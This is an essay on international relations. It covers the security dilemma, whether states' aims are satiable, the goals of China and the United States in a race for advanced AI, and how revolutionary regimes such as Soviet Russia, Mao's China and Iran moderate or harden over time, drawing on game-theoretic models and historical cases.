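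Niskanen suggested that a legislature could pay an agency's most senior staff more when they deliver the same output on a smaller budget. This would turn some of them from budget maximisers into savers, but he admitted that it would require better measures of output than existed. Output is especially hard to measure in defence, where the most valuable output is preventing war.

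## States that seek security and states that seek expansion

A government may want a strong army to protect the country, to expand it, or both, and its rivals usually can't tell which. If it buys missiles to feel safer, it also becomes better able to attack. Its neighbour then feels less safe and buys missiles too, and both have spent a great deal without becoming safer. This is the *security dilemma*, and it can turn two states into enemies even if neither wants anything the other has.

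The political scientist Charles Glaser, who summarised his theory for the magazine GW Research (2011), thinks the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easy and when preparing to defend looks like preparing to attack. Wide oceans make it milder. So do nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike, because they let a weak state deter a much stronger one. AI may make the dilemma worse in some areas. For example, a system that finds software flaws can help a state repair its own networks or break into another state's, and outsiders can't tell which it intends.

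### Greedy states can be satiable

In *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), Glaser divides states by motive. A *security seeker* wants power only to protect what it has, while a *greedy state* would expand even if it were safe. Mistaking one for the other is harmful. Glaser (2024) explains in *Fear Factor* that the usual advice is to deter a greedy state, but a military build-up against an insecure state may add to the fear behind its behaviour.

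A greedy state needn't be resource-hungry. Randall Schweller argued in 1994 that *revisionist* states, which want to change the existing order, differ greatly in how much they want. He called those with limited aims jackals and those with unlimited aims wolves. A jackal that wants one lost province would not risk everything to get it, and a guaranteed share that included the province could satisfy it. No share would satisfy a wolf, which values what it wants so much more than what it has that it will risk its own existence.

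After three wars had united Germany by 1871, Otto von Bismarck declared the country "saturated", meaning that it sought no more territory. For the next two decades he mostly behaved accordingly in Europe. He built alliances to isolate France and took no land for Germany when he hosted the Congress of Berlin in 1878. But Germany acquired colonies in Africa and the Pacific in 1884 and 1885, and it kept Alsace and part of Lorraine, which France wanted back.

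Bismarck may have been sincere, but his declaration didn't bind his successors. Wilhelm II dismissed him in 1890. That year Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse, and by 1894 Russia had allied with France. From 1897, German leaders demanded a "place in the sun" and built a battle fleet to challenge Britain. Glaser counts this naval race among the flawed policies that left a state less secure than the alternatives would have. Weeks after the First World War began, the chancellor's office drafted war aims that included taking land from France and Belgium.

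### Whether only dominance is safe

John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that whether a state seeks security or expansion makes little difference to its behaviour. No world government will rescue a state under attack, every great power can do others serious harm, and nobody can be sure what a rival wants now, let alone what its leaders will want in twenty years. The safest course is therefore to become too strong to attack. Since oceans make it nearly impossible to conquer the world, he expects great powers to try to dominate their own region and stop anyone else from dominating another.

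*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes the general view of *offensive realists* such as Mearsheimer, which is that a state must act as if others were certain to be hostile, however unlikely their hostility is. Even Mearsheimer's states can be satisfied, because he thinks a state would want to keep things as they are if it were the only one in the world to dominate its region. But only one state can hold that position, so two security seekers that both need it can't both be satisfied.

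Glaser and Andrew Kydd reply that a state seeking security can often show that this is its aim. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) finds that restraint can build trust if trustworthy states are more willing than others to take risks to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes illustrate Kydd's later version of the model with the following values for a single encounter.

| What the two states do | Value to a security seeker | Value to a greedy state |
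|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 2 | 1 |
| It arms and the other shows restraint | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It shows restraint and the other arms | −1 | −1 |

Each state knows its own type but not the other's. Suppose each thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker, and greedy states always arm. In a single encounter, a security seeker can expect at most 0 if it shows restraint (1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1). If it arms, it can expect 1/3 when other security seekers show restraint. Two security seekers would therefore both arm and get 0, although they could have had 2 each.

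Now suppose they meet twice, with equal stakes, and see each other's first move before making their second. Suppose also that everyone assumes any state that shows restraint in the first round is a security seeker.

- A security seeker that shows restraint gets 4 over the two rounds if the other is also a security seeker and −1 if it isn't, for an average of 2/3. Arming would bring it only 1/3.
- A greedy state that shows restraint gets 1 from a security seeker in the first round and 2 by betraying it in the second, but loses 1 if the other is greedy. The average is 1/3, while arming immediately brings 2/3.

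Each type therefore does what the other side expects of it, so two security seekers can recognise each other and cooperate in the second round. Restraint works as a signal because a greedy state would have to give up the chance to exploit the other side immediately.

With these values, however, this works only if the first round matters between two thirds and twice as much as the second. If it mattered only a fifth as much, the greedy state would do better to pretend to be a security seeker, and if it mattered three times as much, restraint would be too dangerous for a real security seeker.

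Kydd shows that however little the two sides trust each other, there is some suitable range for how much the first round matters relative to the second. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. If each side saw only a 10% chance that the other was a security seeker, the first round would have to matter between 0.20 and 0.25 times as much as the second, and no government can measure stakes that precisely.

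Small gestures would reveal little about a state's aims in a contest over advanced AI, because the prize is large enough to make deception worthwhile. To signal convincingly that it seeks security rather than expansion, a state would have to reduce its own chance of winning, for example by giving up some of its computing power.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students at Purdue University. They randomly paired the participants, gave each the incentives of one of the two types, and told them how likely their partner was to be a security seeker. They also varied the stakes of the first round. Security seekers made up less than 60% of the participants who showed restraint when those stakes were a fifth of the second round's, and nearly 85% when the stakes were double the second round's. Cooperation between two security seekers was most common at intermediate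 stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

But cooperation was much less common than the theory predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, two security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round, and many didn't. Low initial trust also reduced cooperation more than predicted. Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism fails as an account of rational states but may describe how suspicious people behave. Leaders have better information than the students in the experiment, who were playing for a dollar, but they also have far more to lose.

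Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw several tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without requiring anything in return. An expansionist leader would hardly have done that, and even sceptical Americans gradually changed their minds. The Soviet Union collapsed within three years, largely for domestic reasons, but a government that fears for its own survival may still conclude that restraint is dangerous.

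### Whether conquest still happens and still pays

If abundance makes states less greedy, richer states should already be less interested in taking land. Data on conquest collected by the political scientist Dan Altman help to test this. In *What the History of Modern Conquest Tells Us about China and India's Border Crisis* (2020), he counts only four attempts to conquer a whole country between 1945 and July 2020, but 66 seizures of part of a country. Most seizures covered no more than a province. Since about 1990, most have avoided the defender's military positions, and only about a third of those caused any deaths.

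In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Dan Altman doubts that a norm against conquest explains why large conquests became rare. Small seizures of thinly populated, undefended land didn't decline, so he infers that states are avoiding war more than conquest. The aggressor still held the land at the end of the initial crisis in about half of attempted conquests, and a decade later in about 40%, which is a good success rate for changing the status quo by force.

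Much of the land that states dispute is almost worthless. India's prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru said that not a blade of grass grew in Aksai Chin, the high desert that India and China fought over in 1962. Another member of parliament pointed to his own head, where nothing grew either, and asked whether he should cut it off.

Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that neither material value nor ethnic ties can explain most seizures of territory since 1945. They think people more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that officers' careers are often part of the reason. Dan Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, also emphasises image and domestic politics, according to a summary from Dartmouth's Dickey Center (2026). Making a state richer won't remove these motives, because they aren't about wealth.

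Wealth seems to reduce the appetite for land itself. In *Prosperous pacifists*, Gartzke and Rohner (2010) tested whether development discourages territorial conflict by making countries harder to exploit or by making potential attackers less interested. They found that only the attacker's development mattered. An unpublished paper by Knutsen (2009) also finds that rich countries seldom fight each other and are less likely than poor ones to attack their neighbours.

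However, *To conquer or compel* finds that rich states fight more often to make others follow policies they prefer and to police areas such as the high seas. Development makes them less interested in territory but better able to send forces abroad. States' wish for land may therefore be largely satiable, while their wish for influence persists as they grow rich, much as it does in rich people. None of this research can show what a thousandfold increase in wealth would do.

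Russia's war in Ukraine is the clearest recent counterexample. Russia was already the world's largest country by area, and it was well off by global standards. Its annexation of Crimea in 2014 was almost bloodless and, except for its size, typical of modern seizures. In February 2022 it abandoned this cautious pattern and sent troops towards Kyiv, and that September it claimed four more Ukrainian regions, parts of which it didn't control.

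A guarantee that Ukraine would never join NATO probably wouldn't have satisfied Vladimir Putin. Some scholars, including Mearsheimer, blame Russia's invasion of Ukraine on fear of NATO, and that fear may have contributed. But annexing Ukrainian regions and claiming that Russians and Ukrainians are one people both go well beyond what that fear would require. Russia also reacted mildly when Finland joined NATO in 2023, which more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia.

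Ukraine accepted something like a guaranteed share in 1994. It gave up the nuclear weapons left on its soil, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders, but nobody was bound to enforce the promise. *The Return of Conquest?*, an essay on Russia's invasion, warns that the war may encourage more states to absorb others by force. The war could also make other states less willing to give up weapons in return for promises.

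### What China says it wants

*Is China a Status Quo Power?* (Johnston, 2003) compared China's conduct with a set of indicators and found that in some areas it resembled that of a *status quo power*, a state broadly content with the existing order. China's economy is now many times larger, so the finding may be out of date.

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What Does China Want?* after studying 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. According to their introduction, reprinted by the newsletter Pekingnology, they examined phrases about "struggle", the rise of the East, and having no intention to replace the United States. They conclude that China's leaders worry mainly about staying in power, and that their aims abroad are limited to secure borders, trade, and sovereignty over places they regard as Chinese, above all Taiwan. Most of these aims date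 back to the nineteenth century or earlier, and Kang and colleagues find that they haven't expanded as China has become more powerful.

On this reading, China is satiable. Whether it is also greedy depends on whether Taiwan is already part of China, which is disputed.

Many American scholars and officials disagree. Rush Doshi, who helped shape China policy under Joe Biden, argues that China has long planned to displace the United States as world leader. Stephen Walt thinks China would like to dominate Asia and use that position to revise the international order. An essay in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune argues that China's new armed forces suit aims beyond survival, and compares China with Germany after Bismarck. But forces designed to take Taiwan and keep the American navy away would also look larger than survival requires.

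A reader of Pekingnology pointed out a serious weakness in Kang and colleagues' evidence. Rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate others, so China's official language would sound much the same whether or not it had such ambitions. Pekingnology replied that the government teaches the peaceful message in schools and to 100 million party members, so contradicting it would be politically damaging. This is reasonable, but a government that controls the press can also change the message. For example, Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile lost influence under Xi.

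In *China's Grand Strategy under Xi Jinping*, Goldstein (2020) takes a position between the two camps. He describes a strategy of reassuring other countries, reforming international institutions and resisting challenges to China's core interests. Such a strategy could satisfy a state with limited aims, or gain time for one whose aims were growing.

### What the United States says it wants

American administrations of both parties have defined their technology goals relative to rivals. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in areas such as advanced chips, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. In January 2025 Donald Trump signed an order making it US policy to sustain and enhance American "global AI dominance". His AI plan that July called for "unquestioned and unchallenged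 global technological dominance".

If American leaders literally mean that they want to lead, they can't accept a settlement in which China is an equal. This doesn't prove that the United States is greedy, because Mearsheimer would expect a frightened state to want the same lead.

Trump has also revived territorial claims that American presidents had long avoided. Shortly before taking office in 2025, he refused to rule out using force to gain Greenland and the Panama Canal, and spoke of using economic pressure to make Canada a US state. In January 2026 he threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plans for Greenland, but he withdrew the threat within days and said he wouldn't use force. Polls found little public support for taking the island, so the claim reflects one president's aims more than a lasting national desire for territory.

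### The same tests for both

The five tests for actors that seek resources give mixed results for both states.

China has specified most of the territory it wants, though its claims include most of the South China Sea. Under its 2017 AI plan, China aims to become the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, which no fixed amount of computing power could guarantee. The United States used to specify how large a lead in chips was enough, but abandoned that standard in 2022.

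In the 1990s, with the Soviet Union gone, the United States was unusually safe. It cut military spending and annexed nothing, but it also enlarged NATO, and after the attacks of 2001 it overthrew the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq. It seems to have enough land but still want to shape how others live.

China has become much harder to attack over the past thirty years, yet ChinaMed (2026), a research project on China's foreign relations, argues that China has become more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. ChinaMed makes this criticism alongside a summary of replies to Kang and colleagues by Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), in *Correspondence*. In 2020, Chinese soldiers seized disputed ground in Ladakh, and 20 Indian soldiers died in the fighting that followed. Even if a state's aims stay the same, they can become more dangerous when it has better means of pursuing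 them.

Neither the United States nor China readily accepts a substitute for sovereignty over the territory it wants. Trump says he needs Greenland for security, but a 1951 agreement with Denmark already lets the United States keep bases there. Ownership would add few military advantages, and Washington might have to replace the roughly $600 million a year that Denmark gives the island. Trump told the *New York Times* that he considered ownership psychologically important. If China wanted Taiwan only for security, a neutral Taiwan without foreign troops might be enough, but Beijing insists on sovereignty.

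China and the United States have both accepted limits in the past, even when this meant giving up something valuable. The political scientist Taylor Fravel found that China had settled 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, usually receiving less than half of the contested land. The United States handed the Panama Canal to Panama in 1999, under a treaty signed 22 years earlier. Trump later demanded it back, which again shows that one government's restraint does little to bind later governments.

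Neither the United States nor China has yet given up much in AI. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side had planned to give AI that control. Axios reported that Trump and Xi's governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. A state that seeks expansion would also want a channel that can prevent an accident from becoming a war, so agreeing to one doesn't show that a state seeks only security.

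Days later, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord may make American AI safer, but according to the Associated Press it relies on the companies to police themselves. It doesn't limit how far the United States can pull ahead, so it gives China little reassurance.

The evidence fits limited aims better than unlimited ones for most land. The evidence for limited aims is much weaker for influence and the lead in AI, which both governments describe as contests only one side can win.

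### What a guaranteed share would have to contain

States' economic goals would be easier to satisfy than their other goals. China produces about 17% of world output at market exchange rates and the United States about 26%. If world output grew a thousandfold and each received only 5% of it, China would be about 290 times as rich as it is today and the United States about 190 times.

Territorial disputes such as the one over Taiwan are harder to settle because growth doesn't create more land. Taiwan also makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so whoever controls it gains an advantage in AI as well as land. If chip factories became cheaper and more widespread, that reason to fight over the island would disappear, but China would still claim it. Glaser calls Taiwan the most volatile issue between the United States and China and thinks the United States may have to reconsider its policy.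 Any bargain would also affect Taiwan's 23 million people, most of whom want to keep their present status for now. At present, the United States and China could probably accept, at most, an agreement to leave the question open, with China ruling out force and the United States and Taiwan ruling out formal independence.

A share for the Chinese Communist Party would also have to include the party's survival in power. A thousandfold increase in wealth would be worth little to its leaders if an American AI system could help overthrow them. The United States could promise not to attempt this, but it can't promise that its citizens, companies and broadcasters will never criticise the party. American leaders would want matching protection for their elections and for allies such as Japan.

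Standing may be the hardest part, since only one country can lead overall. The United States and China could still lead in different areas, or accept a rule that neither may gain a decisive advantage over the other. China would probably find such a rule easier to accept because it is behind in the most advanced chips, so it would be giving up the hope of a lead rather than an existing one. The United States would have to treat "dominance" as a means to safety and prosperity, and accept having those without dominance.

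Both would also need a way to protect themselves if the other broke the agreement. Glaser is optimistic about relations between the two because the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons let each of them defend its vital interests. AI that could find submarines or disable missile launch systems would undermine that ability. Each side's share would therefore have to include nuclear forces the other couldn't neutralise, and inspections to check that nobody was secretly preparing to do so.

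A state that expects to be far ahead soon has less reason to bargain, and its rival has less reason to believe its promises. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if made before AI begins to accelerate technological progress dramatically. Such an agreement would also have to outlast the leaders who signed it. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and Xi, born in 1953, has no publicly designated successor.

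## What happens to revolutionary and expansionist regimes over time

A new leader may abandon an agreement or give up an ambition that had prevented one. If revolutionary governments usually lose their limitless aims after some years in power, other states can contain them and wait. Otherwise, waiting gives them time to grow stronger.

Colgan (2010), in *Oil and Revolutionary Governments*, calls a government revolutionary if its leader rose through armed force or a mass uprising and then made radical changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion and the power of the head of state. All seven concern domestic policy, so a government can be revolutionary without wanting anything beyond its borders. Some have had large ambitions abroad, such as the Bolsheviks, who called for world revolution.

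### Why governing can moderate a regime

Stronger states punish a regime that ignores them. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition pushes states to copy whatever works for their rivals, a process he called *socialisation*. Leon Trotsky, who became the Bolsheviks' first foreign minister in 1917, expected to issue some proclamations and then close the ministry. By 1922, Lenin was advising Trotsky's successor to avoid big words at a conference with capitalist governments.

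Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Waltz's view that states adopt their competitors' military practices even when these clash with their own ideology. He expected states to become more alike in conduct than in culture or type of government. His theory therefore predicts a revolutionary government's behaviour but not its goals.

New regimes need loans, machinery and embassies. David Armstrong's 1993 book *Revolution and world order* examines how far revolutionary states come to behave like other states, and whether international society changes in response to them. A regime can come to look moderate partly because others have accepted some of its demands. The Bolsheviks denounced colonial rule in 1917, for example, and the United Nations General Assembly did the same in 1960.

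Colgan and Lucas (2017), in *Revolutionary Pathways*, separate the effects of a revolution from those of the leader it brings to power. They found that the upheaval reduced economic growth only briefly, while the leader had a long-term effect on the risk of foreign sanctions. They argue that revolutionary leaders are more willing to challenge the status quo and have publicly committed to doing so. If they are right, a regime may change most when its founders leave.

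A revolutionary party that mainly attracts believers while it is banned also attracts people who want a career once it rules. The Bolsheviks had about 24,000 members in early 1917 and more than 700,000 in 1921, so at most about 3% of the 1921 members had belonged before the revolution.

Officials also acquire things they could lose. Suppose that a rebel in hiding and a government minister both have bounded utility with γ = 2. If an ordinary standard of living is 1, the rebel lives on 0.1 and the minister on 5. Each can join a campaign that will leave them with 10 if it succeeds and 0.05 if it fails. The rebel should join if the chance of success is above 50%, but the minister should join only if it is above 99.5%. Their thresholds differ because the minister has more to lose, not because either is more cautious by nature. However, this makes ministers less willing to fight only if they would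 bear the losses themselves, and they often send other people to fight.

### Why war and success can harden it

Stephen Walt argued in *Revolution and War* (1996) that revolutions make it hard to judge which states are strong and which are hostile. Foreign governments may fear that the revolution will spread, yet think the new regime is too fragile to survive an attack. The revolutionaries may fear an invasion, yet think workers abroad are about to rise up. Each side then sees force as necessary and likely to succeed.

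A regime that survives such a war may come out stronger. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way argue that radical attempts to change society provoke wars that first endanger a regime and then help it build a united leadership and a strong state. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* (Levitsky and Way, 2022), a chapter of the book, begins with the Soviet Union in June 1941, when German armies were destroying its defences. The regime survived, even though years of hunger and Stalin's purges might have been expected to lead to an uprising or a military coup. In a 2022 interview about the book, Democracy Paradox's *Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way on the Durable Authoritarianism of Revolutionary Regimes*, Way argues that Lenin, Stalin and Mao helped their regimes last by recklessly making enemies.

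*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, by Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, analyses all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 and finds that those with origins in violent social revolution were especially durable. They lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for other authoritarian regimes, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change, Part II*. A regime that lasts longer has more time to pursue its original aims, though it may still give them up.

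Revolutions also select leaders who accept risks, since cautious people seldom start and win one. Colgan adds that successful revolutionaries have learned to settle disputes by force and have usually removed the institutions that could restrain them. He tested whether revolutionary governments are more aggressive by studying 170 countries between 1945 and 2001, classing 84 of their 1,076 governments as revolutionary. The table shows his estimates of how many international disputes an otherwise typical state would start each year to change the status quo.

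| | Other governments | Revolutionary governments |
|---|---|---|
| Not a major oil exporter | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Net oil exports worth at least 10% of GDP | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Revolutionary governments without oil started about 46% more disputes than other governments, while those with oil started more than four times as many. Colgan attributes this difference to oil income, which rulers can easily control and use to buy support, so they are less likely to lose power if a foreign adventure fails. Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, faced opposition at home when he continued the war with Iraq after 1982, but he isolated his opponents and fought on for six more years.

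Oil wealth that rulers controlled directly seems to have freed revolutionary leaders to act on aims they already had, although Drexler's argument implies that wealth should make governments more cautious. Oil exporters without revolutionary governments fit the argument better, since they were no more aggressive than other states. Advanced AI could pose the same risk by giving rulers similar wealth, if machines produced most of a country's income and the state owned the machines.

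The evidence is limited because the disputes range from threats to full-scale wars, and the lower right-hand figure rests on only 125 years of government, mostly in the Middle East. But Colgan's results barely changed when he left out each important country in turn. He found no similar effect for other minerals, though he had only seven years of data on revolutionary governments with large mineral revenues.

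*Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) finds that revolutions are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict if they produce a *personalist dictatorship*, in which no strong institution can restrain or punish the leader. Russia's revolution of 1990–91 had an elected president and dispersed power, and Colgan thinks this helps explain why Russia didn't become markedly more aggressive in the following years.

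Success can also make a regime more ambitious. Each victory adds resources, makes the next attempt look easier, and discredits the people who advised against attempting it.

### Soviet Russia

The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and expected revolutions across Europe to follow soon. In March 1919 they founded the Communist International, or Comintern, to help bring these about. In the summer of 1920 the Red Army marched on Warsaw, and Lenin hoped the advance would open the way to Germany. Polish forces defeated the Red Army in August.

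The Bolsheviks changed course quickly. In one week of March 1921, they made peace with Poland, began allowing private trade at home and signed a trade agreement with Britain in which they promised to stop propaganda against the British Empire. Germany recognised their government in 1922, Britain and France in 1924 and the United States in 1933. The Soviet Union joined the League of Nations in 1934.

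Stalin adopted the doctrine of "socialism in one country" in 1924. It held that the Soviet Union could build socialism without waiting for revolutions elsewhere, which sounded like a satiable aim. The Comintern nevertheless continued its work until 1943. Britain broke off relations in 1927, accusing the Soviet government of spying and spreading propaganda, and restored them two years later.

Stalin's opportunity to expand came in August 1939, when he made a pact with Hitler. Within a year he had taken eastern Poland, the three Baltic states, and parts of Finland and Romania. After the Second World War, he imposed communist governments on much of eastern Europe. Fear partly explains this, since about 27 million Soviet citizens had died in the war. But a government that had become content with its borders would have had more reason to guarantee Estonia's neutrality than to annex it.

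Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power after Stalin's death in 1953, had fought in the Red Army but hadn't led the revolution. He declared in 1956 that war with capitalist states wasn't inevitable, but put nuclear missiles in Cuba six years later. His successors sent troops into Afghanistan in 1979. Replacing the founders therefore changed official doctrine long before it ended the contest for influence.

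The clearest change came in 1989, when Mikhail Gorbachev let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall, though he still had hundreds of thousands of troops there.

### China from Mao to Deng

The Chinese Communist Party won power in October 1949 and was at war with American forces in Korea a year later. In 1957 Mao Zedong told communist leaders in Moscow that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity but would destroy imperialism and leave the rest of the world socialist. If he meant it, almost no risk would have deterred him. In the 1960s China armed or trained rebels in several countries, and during the Cultural Revolution it recalled nearly all its ambassadors.

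Punishment by a stronger state did more to end China's isolation than any change of leader. After Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, Mao had reason to fear an attack by the much better-armed Soviet Union, and he turned to the United States. China took its seat at the United Nations in 1971, and Mao received Richard Nixon in February 1972.

Mao was then 78. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* analyses more than 100,000 pairings of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, older leaders were more likely to start disputes and to escalate them, but in personalist regimes they were less likely to do so. Mao's last years fit the personalist pattern, though the Soviet threat is a simpler explanation for his change of policy.

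Mao died in 1976, and Deng Xiaoping began opening the economy in December 1978. Deng wanted trade and good relations with the rest of Asia, and China's support for foreign rebels made both harder to get. In 1981, for example, a radio station that Malayan communists ran from Chinese territory closed after Singapore's prime minister complained to Deng about it.

Deng doesn't fit the idea that administrators moderate a regime after its founders leave. He was a founder himself, having taken part in the Long March of the 1930s and commanded troops in the civil war. He also invaded Vietnam in February 1979 and continued to support the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists who had killed well over a million people. China had largely stopped trying to spread revolution, but it was still willing to use force for national aims, and scholars disagree about how far those aims now extend.

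### Iran, 1979 to 2026

Iran's revolutionaries overthrew the Shah in February 1979. Their constitution promised support for the struggles of the oppressed everywhere, and in November students seized the American embassy and held its staff for 444 days. Iraq invaded in September 1980. By the summer of 1982, Iran had recovered most of its lost territory and Iraq was offering to settle, but Khomeini sent his army into Iraq.

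Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire with Iraq in July 1988, comparing the decision to drinking poison, and died the following year. Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, president from 1989, sought foreign investment and better relations with Iran's Arab neighbours, as did his successor, Mohammad Khatami. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

Throughout these years, however, Iran armed allied militias, above all Hezbollah in Lebanon, and its leaders continued to reject Israel's existence. The 2015 agreement gave Iran's moderates little lasting advantage. The United States withdrew from it in 2018, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

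On 28 February 2026, Israeli and American strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Geo News' *Who is Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's new supreme leader?* (2026) reports that one member said the choice followed the late Khamenei's advice that the leader should be "hated by the enemy". Mojtaba had opposed reformers who wanted to engage with the West. CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader’s son as successor* (2026) interpreted his appointment as a decision to commit more firmly to his father's hardline course.

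It is unclear how much Iran's new supreme leader decides. *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reports that he did not attend the main funeral ceremonies for his father in July or send a written message. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who have made decisions together since his father was killed. Donald Trump called Iran's new leaders "very rational" and "not radicalized", but he had an interest in presenting the war as a success. ABP Live reports that the Revolutionary Guards, the armed force that protects the revolution, have gained influence. In November, Khamenei issued a message telling their volunteer militia to expand its reach across Iranian society.

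Waltz's theory suggests that such severe punishment should make Iran more cautious. Levitsky and Way's account suggests that war could unite Iran's leaders, though the account mainly concerns wars soon after a revolution, not 47 years later. Both could be right, since a united and hostile government can still avoid a fight it expects to lose.

### Regimes that others destroyed first

Adolf Hitler came to power in January 1933 and learned over the next several years that his gambles succeeded. His generals feared a French attack when he sent troops into the Rhineland in March 1936, but France did not attack. He annexed Austria in March 1938. That September he called the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, his last territorial demand in Europe. Britain and France agreed to let him take it, which undercut a plan by German officers to remove him if he started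 a war.

In September 1938 Hitler said the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe, but he occupied Prague within six months. He then conquered Poland, France and much of the rest of Europe, and attacked the Soviet Union in June 1941. The regime ended in May 1945, after 12 years, without having moderated. This again shows that a regime's claim about how much would satisfy it is, on its own, weak evidence that it will stop there.

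The Islamic State declared a caliphate in June 2014 and claimed authority over Muslims everywhere. It rejected permanent borders in principle, so a guaranteed share would not have satisfied it. A coalition took its last town in Syria in March 2019, though it survives as an armed movement. The Khmer Rouge repeatedly attacked Vietnam, which drove them from power in January 1979, after they had governed Cambodia for less than four years.

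Studying only the revolutionary regimes that lasted makes moderation seem more common and faster than it is, because it leaves out those destroyed before they could moderate. As a made-up example, suppose that each year a radical regime has a 3% chance of moderating and a 7% chance that its enemies will destroy it, and that moderate regimes are safe. Of 100 radical regimes, 30 will eventually moderate, after ten years on average. A historian who studied only those 30 would conclude that radical regimes moderate in about a decade. If none were destroyed, the average would be 33 years, because the slower ones would also survive long enough to moderate.

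A list of surviving revolutionary regimes can also leave out moderate ones. Levitsky and Way find that revolutionary governments that compromised early, such as those in Bolivia and Nicaragua, tended to be less stable. Some moderate regimes are therefore missing because they lost power to opponents at home.

### Whether ends changed or only means

A regime that stops attacking stronger neighbours may still want what it wanted before. Khomeini's remark about poison is evidence of this, because he was unusually frank about hating his own change of policy. The Soviet promises of 1921 were probably also reluctant, as Lenin's government had just lost a war and faced famine.

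A regime's behaviour is more informative when pressure on it eases. Stalin expanded as soon as Hitler offered him the chance. When the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, Iran lost its most dangerous neighbour and used the opportunity to build up armed allies in Iraq. By contrast, Gorbachev gave up territory that his army could have held, at least for a time. Economic trouble pushed him towards retreat, but earlier Soviet leaders had sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968.

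A regime that changes its methods can gradually change its goals as well. Officials who spend their careers negotiating trade agreements may come to value trade, and a party that teaches a moderate doctrine for tactical reasons will recruit people who believe it. The shift takes at least a generation of recruits, and hardliners can interrupt it by promoting only those who still hold the original belief.

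Foreign powers can also interrupt a regime's moderation. Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya in 1969, sponsored armed groups around the world and gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003. Eight years later, rebels overthrew and killed him with the help of NATO air strikes. NATO's stated reason for intervening was his attacks on his own citizens, but North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its nuclear weapons.

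### How long moderation takes

Colgan considered whether leaders who had ruled for at least 25 years might no longer be revolutionary. Leaving out their later years did not significantly change his results, but few leaders had lasted that long, so we can infer little from this about when revolutionary leaders moderate. Individual cases vary widely.

| Regime | First major accommodation | Years after taking power | Clearer change of aims | Years after taking power |
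|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Russia (1917) | Trade agreement with Britain, 1921 | 3 | Retreat from eastern Europe, 1989 | 72 |
| China (1949) | Nixon's visit, 1972 | 22 | Deng's reforms, from 1978 | 29 |
| Iran (1979) | Ceasefire with Iraq, 1988 | 9 | None clear by 2026 | More than 47 |
| Libya (1969) | Surrender of weapons programmes, 2003 | 34 | None clear by 2011 | More than 42 |
| Nazi Germany (1933) | None | Destroyed after 12 | None | Destroyed after 12 |
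| Islamic State (2014) | None | Lost its territory after 5 | None | Lost its territory after 5 |

Where conduct changed at all, the change took between three and 34 years, and a convincing change in aims took decades. The choice of events is debatable, and treating China's seat at the United Nations or Iran's nuclear agreement as decisive would give different numbers.

Some forecasters expect AI to transform the balance of power much faster than that. MacAskill's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. With the invented 3% annual chance of moderation, and no risk of destruction, a radical regime would have a 14% chance of moderating within five years and 60% within thirty. Waiting would therefore be reasonable if the transition took decades, as many experts expect, but unwise if it took five years.

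AI could also weaken the pressures that have moderated regimes. A state with a decisive lead would have no stronger state to fear. If its machines could do their own research and make most of what it needed, it would depend less on trade and recognition. Medical advances might keep its founder alive and in office much longer, and AI systems trained to serve the founder's aims could replace officials who might have grown cautious or corrupt.

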